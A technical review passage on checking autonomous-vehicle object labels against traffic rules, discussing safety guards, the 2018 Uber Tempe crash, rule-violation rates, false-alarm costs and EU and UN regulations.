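Many end-to-end networks still report objects, because this makes them easier to train and debug. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) use these reports in a guard that checks the network's final command. The guard also uses a map of the scene from above, radar measurements and the planned path. It limits the throttle, brakes and steering using five rules, which cover obstacles, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering. If the network's command exceeds a limit, the guard replaces it with the closest command within the limits. In simulation, the guard raised the success rate by 15 per cent and reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53 per cent, without retraining the network.

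The guard enforces the rules but doesn't check the labels, so a false label can make it intervene wrongly. For a pedestrian in the car's path at distance d, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could stop in time, √(2ad), where a is the braking rate. It then subtracts the closing speed and divides the result by a fixed speed to get a limit between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle).

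Suppose the car is following a van at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with a gap of 15 metres. If both can brake equally hard, the guard's rule for vehicles requires a gap of only the distance the car covers before its brakes respond, perhaps 3 metres. But if the network mistakes a picture of a pedestrian on the van's doors for a real one, the guard applies the pedestrian rule, which uses the worst-case closing speed. With a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared and a fixed speed of 5 metres per second, the limit is (12.2 − 13.9)/5, or about −0.33, so the guard would apply a third of full braking even though the car was following the van safely.

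*SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks the actions proposed by a driving system based on a multimodal language model, which takes in video and describes what the car should do next. Separate recognition models supply facts such as "there is a stop sign", and a Markov logic network combines these with weighted traffic rules to check each action. A situation that satisfies a rule with a weight of 2 is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as an otherwise identical one that breaks it. On one set of driving recordings, the whole system chose the right behaviour 13 per cent more accurately than the best previous method, but this gain also includes the effects of a new training loss and a search for similar past scenes.

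If a recognition model reports a stop sign pictured on a billboard, SafeAuto's rules favour stopping, because the program treats the sign as an observed fact. A developer could use the same mathematics to test the label instead. For example, the program could infer whether an object is a cyclist from the detector's score and the type of road, and the rule against cyclists on motorways would lower that probability when the car is on one.

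In an end-to-end system, however, correcting the label may not change how the car drives. Autoware's planner receives the label, so removing "cyclist" removes the reason to stop. In an end-to-end network, the list of objects can be a by-product, while the driving command comes from internal features that the correction doesn't change. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues point out that developers can add object reports to a network that lacks them without altering how it drives. But then nothing ensures that the reports match whatever made the network brake.

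A network can also follow the rules in training without learning to recognise the objects they refer to. Suppose developers train a network with the rule that a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, but label only the correct action, not the objects. The network could confuse red lights with pedestrians and still stop every time. The mistake may only appear when another rule treats red lights and pedestrians differently. Researchers call this problem a reasoning shortcut, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) introduces it with a simplified driving task.

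Another option is to apply the rules only to the car's driving. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) uses symbolic traffic rules to fine-tune models that turn images and language into driving actions, and measures how often the fine-tuned models break those rules. This could teach a car to stop at red lights, but might not keep it from braking for a picture, since unnecessary caution often breaks no rule. The monitor by Adejumo and colleagues is better suited to catching this error, because it compares the car's action with the action appropriate to the scene. If the car brakes hard behind a van on a clear motorway, the monitor can flag the braking as a mistake even if the network never reported a cyclist.

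## When the road user is real and breaking the rule

The main objection to checking labels against traffic law is that real people break the law, and are often in danger because of it. Nearly everyone on foot in a fast traffic lane is either breaking a rule or there for a reason the car can't detect, such as a broken-down vehicle. A program that discarded every detection implying an offence would miss all of them.

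This would barely show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Suppose, as before, that 1 in 10,000 real cyclists is on a motorway. If the car discards every cyclist detection there, the share of all cyclists it misses rises by only 0.01 percentage points, but it misses every cyclist on a motorway.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 72 km/h, the speed limit, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

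Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of objects with that label. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other", meaning unknown, had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

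Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the lane to the left |
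| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 8.4 metres in 5.6 seconds, about the width of two lanes on that road. This sideways movement was the best sign of danger, but the software lost it each time it relabelled her. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict her path, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

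At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer past her on the right, predicting that she would stay still, but she was walking from left to right, towards that side. By 1.2 seconds the plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency.

Uber had programmed the car to hold back hard braking for one second at this point, because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded until the delay ended. By then the car couldn't avoid the crash within Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, and Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h. If the brakes had reached the limit immediately at 1.2 seconds, it would have hit her at roughly 30 km/h.

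### What the crash shows about legal assumptions

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, first reported in *New NTSB report is out* (2019) that Uber's software couldn't recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks, then corrected this. The NTSB's wording is inconsistent. One passage attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the lack of a crosswalk, but according to another, the software could identify pedestrians and didn't give them the goal of crossing there. The description of the design supports the second explanation, since the software could predict from a person's movement that they would cross away from a crosswalk, as long as it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

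The software's known assumption that road users obey the law was therefore in how it predicted their paths. There is no good evidence that it rejected the correct label because Herzberg was breaking the law. Templeton argues that the flaw in predicting pedestrians' paths played no part, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB counts that flaw among the reasons for the wrong prediction, along with the changing labels and the lost tracking history. Templeton's argument is better on this narrow point, but the related assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes clearly did matter, because the software had so little history left to correct it.

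The crash also shows how a traffic-rule check could go wrong. Arizona law allows pedestrians to cross between neighbouring junctions with traffic lights only at marked crosswalks, so the correct label, "pedestrian", implied an offence. A vehicle waiting near a turning lane, or a bicycle travelling along a lane, would have seemed lawful. A check that lowered belief in labels that implied an offence would therefore have favoured "vehicle" and "bicycle", the labels that led to the wrong predictions.

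Even a justified correction could have caused trouble in Uber's software, because changing an object's label would have erased the record of its past movement. Any program that corrects labels needs to preserve that record.

But legal assumptions were only part of the cause. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked up about a second before the impact. The board also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, insufficient state oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

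Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the Uber software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it could predict a pedestrian crossing anywhere and would keep an object's history when the label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation doesn't show how much each change helped.

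### How often people break the rules

If real road users break a rule with frequency f, an apparent violation can lower the odds that a detection is real to no less than f times their previous value. The odds fall that far only if every false detection appears to break the rule.

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, measured some of these frequencies for drivers. They translated German rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of the logic that Manas and Paschke use. They then checked whether recorded traffic at one merge in Germany and one in China followed the rules. The last column of the table below applies the limit to the German figures, starting from odds of 99 to 1 that a detection is real.

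| Rule | Violations in Germany | Violations in China | Lowest possible odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let vehicles merge alternately where a lane ends | about 1% of vehicles | over 2% of vehicles | 1 to 1 |
| Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead | about 8% of the time | about 4% of the time | 8 to 1 |
| Leave a safe gap to the vehicle behind when changing lane | about 1 in 4 lane changes | similar | 25 to 1 |

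After an unsafe lane change, the probability that the vehicle is real would therefore still be at least 96 per cent. A violation of the merging rule could reduce it to 50 per cent, but that would still be no reason to ignore the vehicle.

These rates depend on how the researchers defined a violation. Esterle and colleagues found far more unsafe following distances than an earlier study because they included a reaction time of one second. They also applied German rules to the Chinese drivers, so the Chinese figures don't measure how often those drivers broke Chinese law. A developer would need to measure violations with the same program that will run in the car, since that program's errors also make lawful drivers appear to break rules.

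Automated vehicles break traffic laws too, including most of those that Jian and colleagues monitored. A check based on the assumption that they obey the law more than people do could therefore reject correct detections of these vehicles.

Esterle and colleagues left out pedestrians and cyclists, but the NTSB offers some evidence from Tempe. Three months after the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours along about 150 metres of road with no pavement. A nearby musical event probably raised the numbers, and the count doesn't show how many people crossed. About 16,800 vehicles a day used the northbound side.

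A fleet that drives enough will encounter rare events repeatedly. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. If they encountered someone crossing away from a crosswalk on only 1 trip in 1,000, that would be about 50 encounters. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber's training prepared them for it. The board concluded that people crossing between junctions "should be an anticipated safety risk" in urban testing.

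Signs on the central reservation prohibited pedestrians from crossing, but its brick paving looked like a path, and the nearest crosswalk was about 116 metres away. A map that showed only legal crossings would have left out a place where people had an obvious reason to cross. In a reply to a reader, Templeton suggests that mapping where people are likely to cross could be useful. Such a map would let a program use observed behaviour as well as the law.

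An average for all pedestrians would also understate the risk among those a car most needs to detect. In an earlier NTSB investigation of 15 fatal pedestrian crashes, alcohol or other drugs had impaired the judgement of six pedestrians. That sample is small and the board didn't choose it to measure rule-breaking, but it shows why a check shouldn't rely on pedestrians behaving sensibly.

### What false alarms cost

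Keeping every doubtful detection is risky too. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of them and sideswiped it in eight. The NTSB doesn't report how many of the rear-end crashes followed needless braking, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. The billboard crash in Hubei is clearer evidence of the danger.

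False alarms can also endanger pedestrians indirectly. Uber added its one-second delay because of false alarms, and the delay used up most of the time left after the software registered the emergency. A good check on labels could reduce the pressure to make such compromises.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, on a loop about 1.6 kilometres long, so this is weak evidence of what would happen on motorways.

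Excessive caution can also block a road. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Ziwen Wan, Qi Alfred Chen and colleagues tested three versions of the Apollo and Autoware software that plans a car's behaviour. Their program, PlanFuzz, searched for harmless-looking objects that would make the car behave far too cautiously. Starting from nearly 12,000 simulated situations in eight types of driving scenario, it found nine flaws. Eight could keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop.

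According to Route Fifty's *Roadside Objects Can Trick Driverless Cars*, cardboard boxes and bicycles beside the road made the simulated cars stop on empty streets and at junctions. Chen warns that a stop on a motorway exit could endanger other people. The study shows that such flaws exist, but not how often they stop cars in ordinary traffic.

These objects were real, and a correct label wouldn't necessarily have helped. Even if a bicycle parked beside the road is correctly labelled, the planning software still needs to recognise that it isn't about to move into the lane. That is a different problem from checking whether the bicycle is a picture.

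### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to let a broken traffic rule lower the confidence in a label without deleting the object. Keeping the object isn't enough, though. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software tracked Herzberg until the impact but still predicted the wrong path. The planner also needs predictions for the less likely labels, including a path across the road if the object might be a pedestrian.

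The car can then respond gently while there is time. The car that hit Herzberg was about 74 metres from the point of collision 3.9 seconds before the impact. If it had started slowing then at only 2 metres per second squared, it would have arrived a second later, at about 37 km/h instead of 63. Herzberg would have had longer to walk clear, and the car would have needed less distance to stop if it then braked harder. But a car that responds this way would also slow down for some pictures and for people only waiting to cross.

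Another proposal is never to discard an object in the car's path, but a narrow version of this rule can act too late. Uber's software considered unknown objects possible obstacles only if they were directly in the way, which for Herzberg was 1.5 seconds before the impact. Stopping from 72 km/h at 7 metres per second squared takes about 29 metres, which the car would cover in 1.4 seconds at its original speed, so there was almost no time left to react.

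The protected area should therefore include everywhere from which a person could reach the car's path before the car arrives. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, an object 60 metres ahead is three seconds away. Somebody running at 3 metres per second could cover 9 metres in that time, so the area would have to extend 9 metres to either side of the path at that distance. An area this wide protects a person stepping off the pavement, but it also includes many bus advertisements and shop windows. The cyclists on the van are in the protected area whenever the car follows the van, so a traffic rule alone could never remove them.

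Requiring a second sensor to agree before the car dismisses an object helps, but requiring agreement before it brakes can be dangerous. In Tempe, radar and lidar had both detected something by 5.2 seconds before impact, but they labeled it differently. Herzberg became visible in the camera recordings only about two seconds before impact. A car that waited for the sensors to agree on "pedestrian" might never have braked.

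The lidar check for a flat surface is safer if the software keeps the object whenever lidar has too few points to tell whether the surface is flat. But the check prevents fewer false stops, especially in cars without lidar, because confirmation may arrive too late or not at all.

The best-supported safeguard is to give physical constraints more weight than behavioural rules. In Tempe, a behavioural rule would have made the correct label seem less likely. Physical measurements could have provided evidence against the wrong labels, whether or not pedestrians were allowed to cross there. A person with a bicycle is too short to be a car, and an object moving steadily across the road isn't travelling along a lane.

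Physical constraints need good measurements, though, and Uber's software kept discarding the movement data that would have been most useful. They also miss some false labels, such as when a picture of a cyclist on a van in slow traffic is labeled a real cyclist. The rule against cyclists being towed can prompt a closer look in that case, but a developer should be much more reluctant to let it override a sensor's detection of a solid person.

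### An adversary who knows the filter

An attacker who knows which rules the software uses could make a false object appear lawful. More dangerously, the attacker could make a real hazard appear unlawful without hiding it, by misleading the software about something the rule depends on, such as the type of road.

The best general defence is to make sure no single rule or input can remove an object. Information about the road should come from a source an attacker can't change by altering what the camera sees, such as a protected map. The software should still measure the object's position and movement. Capping the rule's influence limits the damage if the map is wrong.

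These defences make it easier for an attacker to stop the car by placing something in the road that the software isn't allowed to dismiss. Chen points out in Route Fifty that a vehicle can't tell whether somebody left an object there deliberately. A stationary car on a motorway is a hazard, so the software also needs a safe way to get the car moving again once other evidence shows that the path is clear.

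### What regulators require

Traffic law accounts for the possibility that people will break it. Arizona requires pedestrians outside crosswalks to give way, but it also requires drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway". A program that includes only the pedestrian's duty leaves out the driver's duty, which matters most once somebody has stepped into the road.

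The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, including those that carry passengers within a predefined area. It defines "operational safety" as the absence of unreasonable risk from several sources, including false or missed detections and reasonably foreseeable errors by other road users. This definition can cover both a picture of a cyclist mistaken for a real one and a real person crossing in the wrong place.

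The regulation requires vehicles to obey the traffic rules of the country they are in. They must also anticipate critical situations with pedestrians and cyclists, including those hidden from view, and avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions. These duties still apply when the other person is breaking the law. After Tempe, a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee people crossing a city street away from a crosswalk.

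The same regulation requires a vehicle to adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow, but protecting human life has the highest priority. It also allows a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes, which could help a car stuck behind a harmless box. These provisions are from the 2022 text, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March 2026.

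The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that the draft regulation's approval tests didn't systematically include wheelchair users or e-scooter riders. The adopted text names wheelchair users and scooters among the road users that a vehicle may have to detect. A check that is reliable for the usual labels could still fail for wheelchair users and scooter riders, particularly if the detector can only label them as pedestrians or bicycles.

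An earlier UN regulation, number 157, adopted in 2021, covers systems that let a car drive itself within its lane on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited. The ban makes encounters with them less likely but doesn't rule them out. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation uses models of human drivers in three kinds of motorway event to separate preventable crashes, which the system should avoid, from others.

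In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must demonstrate that it complies with traffic rules and poses no unreasonable risk. The law firm Shoosmiths, in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, adds that the driver used for comparison must also be careful, and that the system must respond appropriately in both normal and critical situations. A careful driver brakes for a person in the road without first deciding whether that person is allowed to be there.

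How manufacturers should apply this standard isn't fully settled. The UN forum expects to consider its guidance for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the level of a competent and careful driver. It would allow both comparisons with a reference driver and behaviour-based approaches.

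Needless stops also matter under the UN rules, which address unreasonable disruption to traffic. Another British proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), clarifies that the rules still allow normal interactions that make others adjust their speed, such as slowing for a traffic light. That would probably make it easy to defend dropping back slightly from the van with the pictured cyclists, but not making an emergency stop behind it.

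A manufacturer that uses traffic rules to question labels should therefore test this check with real people or realistic dummies breaking each rule, as well as with pictures. The tests should measure how often the check delays or prevents a necessary response, separately for each rule and type of road. Otherwise, results from thousands of lawful pedestrians could hide a complete failure to respond to the few on a motorway.
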